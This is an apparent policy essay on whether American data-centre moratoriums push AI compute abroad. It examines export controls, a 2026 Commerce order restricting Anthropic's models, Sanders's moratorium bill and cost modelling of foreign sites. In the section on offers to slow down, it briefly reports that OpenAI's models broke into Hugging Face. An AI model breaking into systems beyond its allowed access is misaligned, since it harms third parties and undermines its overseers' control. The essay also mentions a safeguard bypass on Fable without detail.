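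The commenter who challenged Woodruff on political will asked why the government lets Nvidia sell chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped refusing such sales by default and began to review them case by case, under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The eligible chips include Nvidia's H200, and the conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A president who lets a rival buy advanced chips might not stop an American company from moving to France.

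Woodruff called this fair evidence and "a weak update" towards a more permissive administration, but gave three reasons why a departure would be different. American companies profit from chip sales, whereas hardly any American would profit from Anthropic leaving. Officials can defend the sales as a way to make other countries rely on American technology. And the government can stop the sales later, but it would struggle to bring a company back. The last reason is shaky, since chips already delivered to China don't come back either. The other two are convincing about departures, but they also imply that Washington will tolerate American companies building abroad, because those companies keep the profits and spread American technology.

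Woodruff and the commenters also disagreed about whether frontier companies would have anywhere to go. One commenter thought that every country rich enough to host one belongs to the American, Chinese or European sphere, and that Canada is too close to the United States to be an escape. Woodruff replied that a Canada with something close to human-level AI might become much more independent, which is one reason to expect the US government to block a move even to a close ally.

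### The June order against Anthropic

Another commenter doubted Woodruff's claim that moving a model's weights abroad would be illegal, and was closer to the law than the essay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, did restrict exports of the weights of certain advanced models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it deleted the export category for weights. But that June, the Commerce Department had shown that it could quickly restrict a model without such a category.

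On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things without a bypass.

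Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered foreign nationals everywhere, and contrasted it with the administration's previously hands-off approach to AI model exports. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos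 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The episode supports Woodruff's claim about political will. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) also quotes his remark that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit how models spread. An administration that forced two leading models offline within hours, over a flaw their developer considered minor, would probably try to stop that developer from moving to Canada. The administration did back down within three weeks, but the order had taken a product away from hundreds of millions of people. A ban on leaving would not inconvenience customers, so the pressure to lift it would be much weaker.

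The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. But someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to call that a release. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later. The order's legal weakness would matter little if a company tried to leave, because it would have to take the weights with it, and giving a foreigner access to weights probably is a release of technology.

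IEEPA gives presidents less certain authority than Woodruff suggests. Congress has barred them from using it to control "informational materials", and the customer who sued over Fable argues that the term covers the model. If a court agreed, it might stop a president from using the act to hold back weights, though not money or buildings. Courts also ruled against tariffs that Trump imposed under the act. Woodruff thinks this matters little here, because a tariff is a tax and an order to block a transaction is not.

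Orders like the one in June may also drive engineers away, and the president cannot stop them from leaving. The June order locked engineers who were neither citizens nor lawful residents out of their own laboratories' models for two weeks, which gave them a good reason to look for jobs abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories as high as 70%, and concludes that the order locked out most of the engineers. The conclusion is overstated because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or lawful residents.

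### Companies that add sites abroad

A developer that can't build a data centre in Texas needs another site, but it doesn't need to escape the American government. If the new site is in Norway, the company's head office, staff, model weights and bank accounts can stay where they are. Woodruff's argument is about companies that want to leave, but the votes against data centres give companies much more reason to expand abroad than to leave.

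In 2026 the government mostly helped frontier companies expand. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of two groups of countries that face tighter export rules and into a favoured group that is eligible for more exceptions to the licence requirements. Its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there may pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need, but it would lose this exemption if it moved its head office to London.

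The same rule formally rescinded the Biden framework. Woodruff had cited the framework's requirement that companies keep at least half their compute in the United States as a sign that Washington would resist a gradual drift abroad. The Trump administration never enforced that requirement.

Washington could change course without asking Congress. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add any country to the licence list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The day after the rule took effect, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. Woodruff's distinction between taxes and bans would make that tax harder to impose. If the tariff ruling stops a president from raising taxes under IEEPA, Trump would need some other authority for the tax, though perhaps not for an outright ban.

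Leicht wants allied democracies to encourage this kind of expansion until they host a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business. Leicht thinks they can succeed only if they present the expansion as investment in American companies, because the administration would punish anything that looked like poaching. If the plan worked, it would slowly weaken Leicht's argument that a departing company would have no chips to use abroad.

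### Rivals that gain ground

The November rule is mainly meant to stop foreign companies from catching up with American ones, which they can do without any American company moving. Chinese developers that could not import the best American chips had been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The duty falls on whoever ships, owns or runs the chips, which avoids the weakness of the June order, which treated the rental itself as an export.

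China's government published a draft in October that would similarly restrict exports of Chinese AI technology. A Chinese developer that wanted to relocate might then need its government's permission too.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American controls help the rivals they are supposed to hold back. The day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Z.ai advertised it as access that no border could interrupt. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

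These facts are weaker evidence than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. Z.ai must have trained its model well before 12 June, so only the timing of the release and the advertising could have been a response. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But a bank in Brazil that lost access to Fable overnight has a good reason to keep a model it can run itself.

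If American companies cannot leave, a strict national rule would mostly cause a real reduction in frontier AI rather than leakage. Supporters of the rule would welcome that. But the reduction would also let Chinese companies catch up, so Woodruff's argument should do little to reassure people who worry mainly about China.

### Whether a president would use the powers

Trump opposes the backlash, and his administration would almost certainly stop a frontier company from leaving. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The White House also takes a close interest in export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. But the backlash gives companies little reason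 to leave under a president who is on their side, and New York can't stop a developer from building in Alabama. A company would be more likely to want to leave over a quarrel with the president, like the one Anthropic had with the Pentagon.

Using the powers also works against the administration's aim of growing the industry. During the June dispute, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, and that the companies building American data centres count on selling worldwide (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each order that cuts off foreign customers makes the next data centre harder to finance. This is a reason to expect the administration to threaten to use the powers more often than it uses them.

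A government that shared the backlash might act differently depending on which complaint had put it in office. Most opponents of data centres object to higher bills, water use and noise. A president who won on those issues would have no reason to stop a data centre from going to Norway, since that would settle the complaint. A president who won on job losses would have a reason to stop it, because a model running in Norway could still replace American claims clerks. That president would also have reason to keep the developers in the country, where Congress could tax and regulate them more easily.

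If Congress passed a moratorium over a president's objections, the president would still decide which countries go on the licence list and which companies are exempt. Sanders's bill would restrict exports of computing infrastructure by law. Without a clause like that, a president who disliked the moratorium could let companies build the blocked data centres abroad by leaving the export rules as they are.

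## The view that restrictions should reach other countries

Some supporters of restrictions agree with Mueller that developers will build a refused data centre somewhere else, and conclude that the rule should cover the places where developers would go. *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners by researchers at the AI Now Institute who are critical of the big technology companies, argues that states should act because a town's ban can push a project into the next county, and that Congress should act too because a state's ban can push it over the state line. The guide's example is a data centre project that moved across the border into Mississippi after meeting opposition in Memphis, Tennessee.

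This case shows why diversion matters to the people who object, though a single case can't establish how often it happens. When the project moved outside Memphis's jurisdiction, the city's residents lost their say over it, but it still affected their air. Similarly, a new data centre in one town can raise electricity bills across a whole grid region.

The same reasoning applies less well to other countries. A data centre in Norway does not raise bills in Ohio or pollute the air in Memphis. The harms that cross borders are lost jobs and unsafe models, which the local measures of 2026 hardly mentioned. A campaign to extend the rules abroad therefore has to rely on fears that have so far won few votes on data centres.

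### What the federal bill would do

On 25 March, Sanders introduced the most ambitious version of a wider rule, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Section 3 would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres on the day the bill became law. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or server racks that draw very high power. Work already under way would have to stop, presumably including the 6,400-megawatt site in Texas. Existing data centres could keep running, but their owners might not be able to replace old chips with new ones, because the bill counts server racks as part of a data centre and does not define "upgrading".

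The halt has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws under which the government approves AI products before release, workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent displacement. New data centres would also have to create union jobs, receive no subsidies, avoid raising bills or harming the environment, and win the consent of the communities affected. One of those laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. A later Congress could still repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, so they are more the sponsors' opening demands than binding requirements.

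Section 4 of the bill addresses the risk that AI development would move abroad. The Commerce Secretary would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI use, to any country without laws "comparable" to those Section 3 requires. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage, including re-exports from one foreign country to another. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build a dangerous AI. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), describes the ban's aim as global coordination on AI safety.

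The clause makes a move abroad pointless. In the earlier invented example, a national ban led a developer to build its $10 billion data centre abroad, because moving cost only an extra $4 billion. If no foreign host could obtain the chips, the developer would have to cancel the project, which would then count towards the real reduction instead of leakage. A government could get the chips by passing comparable laws, but developers who moved there would then face much the same rules they had hoped to escape.

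This design has a gap, because Section 4 compares foreign laws with the safeguards that would end the moratorium, and a country could adopt those safeguards without halting construction. If Canada passed them before Congress did, American companies could build there while construction in the United States was still illegal. Compute would then move to a country with stricter AI laws than the United States has now. That would work against Purser's aim of keeping American influence over the technology, but it would probably improve safety.

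Section 4 also does not cover chips already in foreign data centres, so American developers could keep renting them. They would find few, because only about 11% of the world's capacity is outside the United States and China, according to the Epoch AI figures.

### Who would count as comparable

The bill does not define "comparable" or set up a process for judging it. The Commerce Secretary, who enforces the ban, would decide. The bill provides no waiver and no exemption for allies.

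A strict reading of the test would probably exclude every country on the first day. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and report serious risks, but it doesn't require a regulator's approval before release or try to prevent job losses. China requires a government security review before a company offers generative AI to the public, so on that one condition it comes closer than most American allies. The United States would also fail, because Congress has not written the laws that the Secretary would use for comparison.

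A strict reading would also cover the countries that the American chip industry depends on. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If Commerce applied the ban to chips made abroad with American technology, as it does with its existing controls, Taiwan could lose the right to install chips from its own factories. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments would both have a strong reason to retaliate and the means to do it.

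Under a loose reading, a Secretary who disliked the moratorium could accept any country with some kind of AI law. Section 4 would no longer let the president leave exports unrestricted, but the president's own appointee would choose which countries qualify.

The mix of conditions also makes agreement harder. A country could review every frontier model before release and still fail the test because it subsidises data centres or lets developers hire non-union builders. A clause that dealt only with safety would be easier for other governments to satisfy, but it would leave out the protections for workers that the bill is meant to provide.

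### Chinese chips

The clause would work best against countries that cannot replace American hardware, and the most likely replacement is Chinese. Chinese chipmakers probably could not fill much of the gap for the first few years. Chinese AI developers have been renting American chips in other countries, which they would have little reason to do if they could get enough good ones at home. A Gulf state that turned to Chinese suppliers would compete with those developers for the same limited output.

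Over a longer period the ban could greatly help Chinese chipmakers, because they would gain every customer that Washington turned away. The Trump administration makes a similar argument for its chip sales to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected that argument at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January. According to the Forum's transcript, he compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing had made the casings. But his objection was to selling chips to China, and it is not a reason to refuse them to Norway or Japan.

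Section 4 would change fairly little for China beyond ending the H200 sales that Commerce now considers case by case. American companies would stop building at home and have almost nowhere to build abroad, while Chinese companies would continue with their own chips. Section 4 would therefore do much more to keep American companies from moving abroad than to keep Chinese companies from catching up.

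None of this is likely to happen soon. PBS reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea of a moratorium when the bill appeared. The Senate text lists no sponsor besides Sanders. The House version, introduced on 24 June, had nine cosponsors in a chamber of 435, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her House office. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. November's elections may bring more support for a new version, but Trump would almost certainly veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.

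### Europe's charge on imported carbon

The EU is trying to stop leakage with a gentler tool. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism puts a charge on imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay roughly what a European producer would have paid in carbon permits for the same emissions, minus any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid. A steelmaker that left Europe to avoid the carbon price would still face it on steel sold to European customers.

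Officials can judge comparability much more easily under this system because they can express it in euros per tonne. A country with a carbon price half as high as Europe's gets half the credit, whereas under Section 4 a country either qualifies or gets no hardware at all.

The two rules also cover trade in opposite directions. The EU charges for imports and leaves foreign factories free to supply the rest of the world. Section 4 restricts exports of equipment but not imports of AI services, so Americans could still buy a service from a company that trained its model abroad on Chinese chips. The equivalent of the EU's charge would be a rule on AI products sold in the United States, wherever their developers trained them. The government approval that Section 3 calls for could be such a rule, but it would arrive only with the laws that end the moratorium.

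It is too early to tell whether the charge keeps production in Europe. Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026, but importers cannot buy the certificates to pay it until February 2027. There may also be little leakage to prevent, since studies of European manufacturers mostly found none.

Other governments have already responded to the EU's border charge, though. Turkey and Brazil have passed laws to create carbon markets, and in 2025 China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium. China had planned an extension for years, so the charge explains only part of that decision. The charge is still the best evidence that one large economy can spread its rules by attaching them to trade. The EU had an advantage that Sanders would lack, because a government that sets its own carbon price keeps revenue that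 Europe would otherwise collect. Even so, Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization and India has objected strongly, though both faced a far smaller cost than a chip embargo would impose.

### Offers to slow down if others do

The bill's findings cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as evidence that the industry would accept a pause. Both said roughly what the bill attributes to them, but their full statements give its sponsors less support.

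In January a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause, and he replied, "I think so." According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. By that reasoning, a moratorium in one country would be useless unless Section 4 could bring in other countries.

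Amodei's phrase "absolutely in favor of trying" comes from a February interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, who had suggested a five-year slowdown agreed between the United States and China. The transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026) shows that Amodei accepted this would slow his own company. He set the condition that both sides could enforce and verify the agreement, which the bill leaves out. He also thought a treaty against AI-designed biological weapons was possible, but he said "it's not going to happen" about an agreement not to build the next most powerful model, because the commercial and military stakes were too high. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he had called the argument that China would jump ahead if Americans slowed themselves down "absolutely correct".

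Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, described the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each choose whether to race or slow down:

both slow: 3 each  
both race: 1 each  
one races alone: 4 for the racer, 0 for the other

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, when both would get 3 if they slowed down. But someone who would sincerely slow down if others did is in an easier position. That person must value racing alone at less than 3, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the others will do, which good verification would be enough to remove. Amodei's remarks about the stakes suggest that he sees company leaders in the easier position and governments in the harder one.

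In the harder case, slowing down becomes the better choice only if racing carries a penalty of more than 1. Section 4 penalizes racing with the loss of American chips. That penalty might well exceed 1 for a Gulf state, but it would be far smaller for China, which already gets so few of them.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. It came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Semafor reports that Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch and could lead to a coordinated slowdown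 if it found major risks.

OpenAI has since paused some of its frontier development without a deal, after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This shows that a company can pause alone, at least partially and after an embarrassing accident, but it is weak evidence that one would accept a long halt while its rivals kept going.

These proposals differ most from the Sanders bill on verification. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could check. Under Section 4 of the bill, the only test is whether a country has comparable laws in effect. A government could pass such laws, receive the chips and never enforce the laws, and the bill would not require the Commerce Secretary to check.

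## Whether data centres move when places refuse them

Sanders wants to stop American developers from building data centres abroad, and critics of moratoriums expect developers to do so. Both assume that a data centre refused in one place will be built in another. How often that happens depends on what it costs to move. The most detailed public estimate is in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. The paper calculates what the same data centre would be worth in each of ten countries.

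### What a year's delay costs

The model assumes a 100-megawatt data centre that runs Nvidia's Blackwell chips and belongs to a large technology company, which pays for it with its own cash. For each country, it subtracts taxes and the costs of chips, construction, power and staff from twelve years of revenue, then adds an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end. It discounts future cash flows by about 6% a year after inflation. On these assumptions, an American site would have a net value of roughly $10 billion.

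Most of the model's inputs hardly vary between countries. Computing equipment makes up 70% to 80% of the cost of building a data centre and sells for about the same price everywhere, so cheap land and labour save little. The model also assumes the same revenue everywhere. Time to power, the period from a project's approval to its first running chips, varies much more, from about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States to 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

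A year's delay would cost the American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks would cost it $338 million. A 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan would cost it $172 million if buyers bore 60% of the tariff.

In the model, a late data centre earns much the same money a year later, so the loss from delay is low even though a full site of this size takes in nearly $200 million a month. At 6% a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.43 billion now, a loss of $570 million, or 5.7%. The discount rate therefore explains nearly all of the result. This calculation leaves out a further harm that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe separately. A developer whose chips start late also trains its next model late, and may lose customers to a rival that did not have to wait. For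 a frontier company, that could easily matter more than the 5.5%.

A one-year delay lowers the value of an American site by 5.5%, which drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A site in Finland, Canada or India must therefore be worth at least 94.5% of an American one built on time, so a developer that already had an approved site in one of those three countries would lose very little by using it.

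Few developers will have a spare site with permits and power, and the model leaves out the time it takes to get one. It counts time only from when a project has its permits and a confirmed source of power, but a developer that a town has just refused must first find other land and get it approved. Suppose a state pauses permits for exactly one year, and the developer needs six months to find an approved site in Finland. Waiting costs 5.5% of the project's value and the search costs about 3.5%, so moving makes financial sense only if the Finnish site is worth at least 98% of the American one. But one industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that companies usually seek permits at several sites at once, often through specialist firms that prepare land and sell it on. A big developer may therefore have a spare site ready, most likely in another American state.

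The estimate for the United States also assumes that the data centres are built in a state that welcomes them, such as Texas, so it already accounts for some diversion within the country. The foreign estimates are less certain, and the UAE's is based largely on a single project, OpenAI's Stargate UAE.

Finally, 100 megawatts is no longer frontier scale. The largest AI data centres reached that size in mid-2024, and by March 2026 the largest drew about a gigawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the results still hold because most costs grow in proportion to size. That is reasonable for costs, but a country that can supply 100 megawatts in two years may not be able to supply a gigawatt at all.

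### An American pause and a Gulf war

In the model's main scenario, a UAE site is worth 3.5% more than an American one. That lead is small compared with the effect of revenue, where a 5% rise would add about 8.5% to a site's value, so a developer should care more about having customers than about being in Abu Dhabi. But an American pause would widen the lead. Finishing a year late would cut the American site's value by 5.5%, leaving it behind the UAE site by 9% of its on-time value, or about $900 million.

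The main scenario leaves out the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). In April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in the UAE, which the UAE denied. Days later Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video that showed Stargate UAE from the air and threatened technology sites if the United States attacked Iranian power plants.

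Phillips-Robins and colleagues added two war scenarios. In a short war, the UAE project opens six months late, construction excluding computing equipment costs 10% more, and insurers charge 0.5% of the capital cost each year. In a prolonged war, the project opens a year late, construction costs 20% more, and insurers charge 1%. The table compares both scenarios with an American site that opens on time and one that opens a year late.

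| UAE scenario | Value of the UAE site | Against a US site on time (100) | Against a US site a year late (94.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 103.5 | 3.5 ahead | 9 ahead |
| Short war | 98.3 | 1.7 behind | 3.8 ahead |
| Prolonged war | 92.2 | 7.8 behind | 2.3 behind |

A long war would therefore hurt the UAE more than a year's pause would hurt the United States. It would also weaken the rule that speed matters most. The prolonged war takes 11.3 points off the UAE site, and if a year's delay hurts about as much there as in America, it accounts for only half of that loss. Insurance and more expensive materials account for the rest. The insurance figure may be too low. One estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite put the price of Gulf war cover at 5% of the insured value, though a company might insure only part of a site.

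### Where refused capacity went before 2026

Several places restricted data centres before the American backlash, mostly because their grids were full. Singapore's pause from 2019 to 2022 is the usual example of relocation, because developers then built many data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, across a strait about a kilometre wide. By mid-2025 Johor had about 5.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity running, under construction or committed, roughly twice as much as a year earlier.

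Johor's total of 5.8 gigawatts is about four times Singapore's entire stock of data centres, which is some 1.4 gigawatts. Singapore's pause certainly moved some capacity abroad, but we can't calculate a leakage rate from these totals, because Singapore never had 5.8 gigawatts of projects to refuse. Johor took the overflow and then attracted demand of its own, including $2.1 billion from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Most of the growth also came after Singapore had started approving projects again, though only in small amounts. The capacity that did move stayed close by, and a company in Singapore can use a data centre in Johor almost as easily as one at home.

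Ireland's data centre industry kept growing despite a restriction on new sites around Dublin. In 2021 the country's energy regulator in effect stopped new grid connections for data centres around the city, which has about 97% of the country's data centres. Data centres used 14% of Ireland's electricity that year and 22% in 2024, because sites that already had connections kept filling up. In December 2025 the regulator opened the grid again on strict terms. A new data centre must have generators or batteries that can cover its full demand and, after a six-year transition, must match 80% of its yearly use with renewable power. The grid operator's middle forecast is that data centres will use 31% of the country's electricity by 2034. Some developers presumably went to other European cities during the restriction, but this is hard to measure because companies rarely announce that a project was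 originally meant for Dublin.

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres in July 2019. A year later, Amsterdam allowed building again but limited further growth to roughly 670 megawatts by 2030. Waits for a grid connection have probably held up more projects than the councils have. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, the longest of any place they compare.

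The Netherlands also has a clear case of a refusal ending a project. Meta planned a data centre of about 200 megawatts at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. After local elections and a vote in the Dutch Senate went against the plan, Meta suspended it in March 2022 and dropped it that summer. Nobody built the data centre in another Dutch town. Some of the capacity may have moved to the data centres Meta kept adding in other countries, but Meta would have built many of those anyway.

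Long queues can push projects elsewhere without any vote. Waits run to seven years in both Germany and Northern Virginia. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium, and the wait in Northern Virginia is one reason developers were already looking at other states before any of those states proposed a ban.

The Memphis project that moved across the state line is a clear example of a data centre being diverted within the country rather than abroad. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a January 2026 news report on a $20 billion data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI planned in Mississippi.

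xAI expanded into Mississippi but did not leave Memphis. Its first large site there, Colossus, has used gas turbines with a capacity of about 460 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated in September that a second, Colossus 2, was the largest AI data centre operating anywhere, with 946 megawatts for its computers. Residents' resistance may have changed where xAI put its next buildings, but it did not leave the company with less computing power. Opposition continued in Mississippi, where the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April 2026, alleging that it had installed 27 gas turbines without an air permit.

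### What the American moratoriums stopped

*Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reported that 127 American jurisdictions besides New York had moratoriums on data centres by August 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported the same week that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. By October another count had passed 300. The counts use different definitions, so comparing them is not a reliable way to measure the increase, but they all show that local halts had become common.

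Local bans had stopped very little data centre development. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centres, checked the projects in moratorium areas one by one, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Developers had planned about 21 gigawatts in those areas, and SemiAnalysis expected delays to only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. That is 11% of the planned capacity there, and small compared with the 38 gigawatts the firm expects to come online in 2027.

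Most of the other moratoriums don't cover the planned site, don't apply to the permit the developer needs, or don't fall when the developer needs it. A town's ban does not apply to a field just outside the town, and a six-month pause does not affect a developer that planned to apply for its permits next year. The blocked amount B, defined earlier, was at most 2.3 gigawatts, not 21, so very little could move to another state or country. People who predicted an exodus and people who hoped for a large real reduction both overestimated how much the local bans would block.

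A count by Data Center Watch, which Korolov cites, suggests a much larger effect. It found that opponents and others had blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's finding, because SemiAnalysis looked only at areas with moratoriums, and a project can fail without one if a council refuses to rezone the land or neighbours sue. Data Center Watch also counts projects that are merely late together with those that stopped for good. Neither count tracks what the developers built next, so neither can be used to calculate a diversion rate.

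Data centre projects also often run late where nobody objects. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, February 2026) reported an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. It listed power constraints, a shortage of grid equipment and local opposition among the causes. The extent of such delays is disputed. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) rejected a widespread claim that half of the year's American capacity would be late or cancelled, and recommended checking individual filings instead. But large transformers now take more than two years to arrive on average. Blaming the votes for every late data centre would therefore overstate their effect.

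### Texas closes and reopens

The SemiAnalysis figures exclude Texas, where developers had built much of what other places made difficult to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which developers avoid political trouble by choosing friendly states, often far from big cities. Texas also connects new power plants to its grid in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country.

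Governor Greg Abbott said in November 2025 that he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development". *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes how he changed course within a year as data centre projects angered Texans. In June 2026 Abbott ordered the grid operator and its regulator to make data centres pay for the infrastructure they need. In August he announced a halt to new grid connections, and in September he ordered the environmental regulator to pause permit approvals for data centres until two state bodies had finished an audit of their demands on power and water.

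The halt did not stop all permitting. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the September order (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). The regulator replied that it was complying (Foxhall, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, 2026). In mid-November, about two weeks after Abbott lost the election, it resumed reviewing permits (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

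The permit pause in the most important state lasted about two months, too short for developers to do anything but wait. A longer pause could do more harm. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium with no fixed end, which developers cannot plan around. In the Carnegie model, a delay of a year and a half costs a site $877 million, much more than a one-year delay.

Texas also shows how quickly a friendly state can change its position. When Trump attacked New York's pause in July, he named Texas and Arizona among the states courting the companies. By September Texas had its own halt, and Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) listed Arizona, Ohio and Oklahoma. In October Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.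 DCD also reported that a state senator in Virginia, the largest data centre market, had proposed a three-year moratorium.

Most of these states have not acted, and many proposals will fail. But if Texas, Virginia, Ohio and Arizona all paused at once, developers would compete for spare power in the remaining states, waits there would get longer, and a site in Canada or Finland would look better than one in Alabama. Because American sites have an advantage of only a few per cent over sites in these countries, developers could move abroad sooner than one might expect given the United States' dominance.

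### Offers from abroad

American voters had little to do with the largest foreign projects so far. Microsoft bought a stake in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024, and in November 2025 it said its spending in the UAE would reach $15.2 billion by 2029. Saudi Arabia founded its state AI company, Humain, in May 2025 and wants 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Construction of Stargate UAE began that summer. All these decisions came before Maine's legislature had voted on any restrictions, so none of the capacity counts as leakage from the restrictions of 2026. Later phases might count if a company enlarges a Gulf site because it cannot build in Texas.

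Companies go to the Gulf mainly for its rich state investors and for governments that can order a utility to serve a data centre first, rather than for cheap energy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also doubt that the Gulf could replace much American data centre construction. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against about 4,300 in the United States. Ten gigawatts of data centres running all year would use 88 terawatt-hours, more than a tenth of the Gulf's supply.

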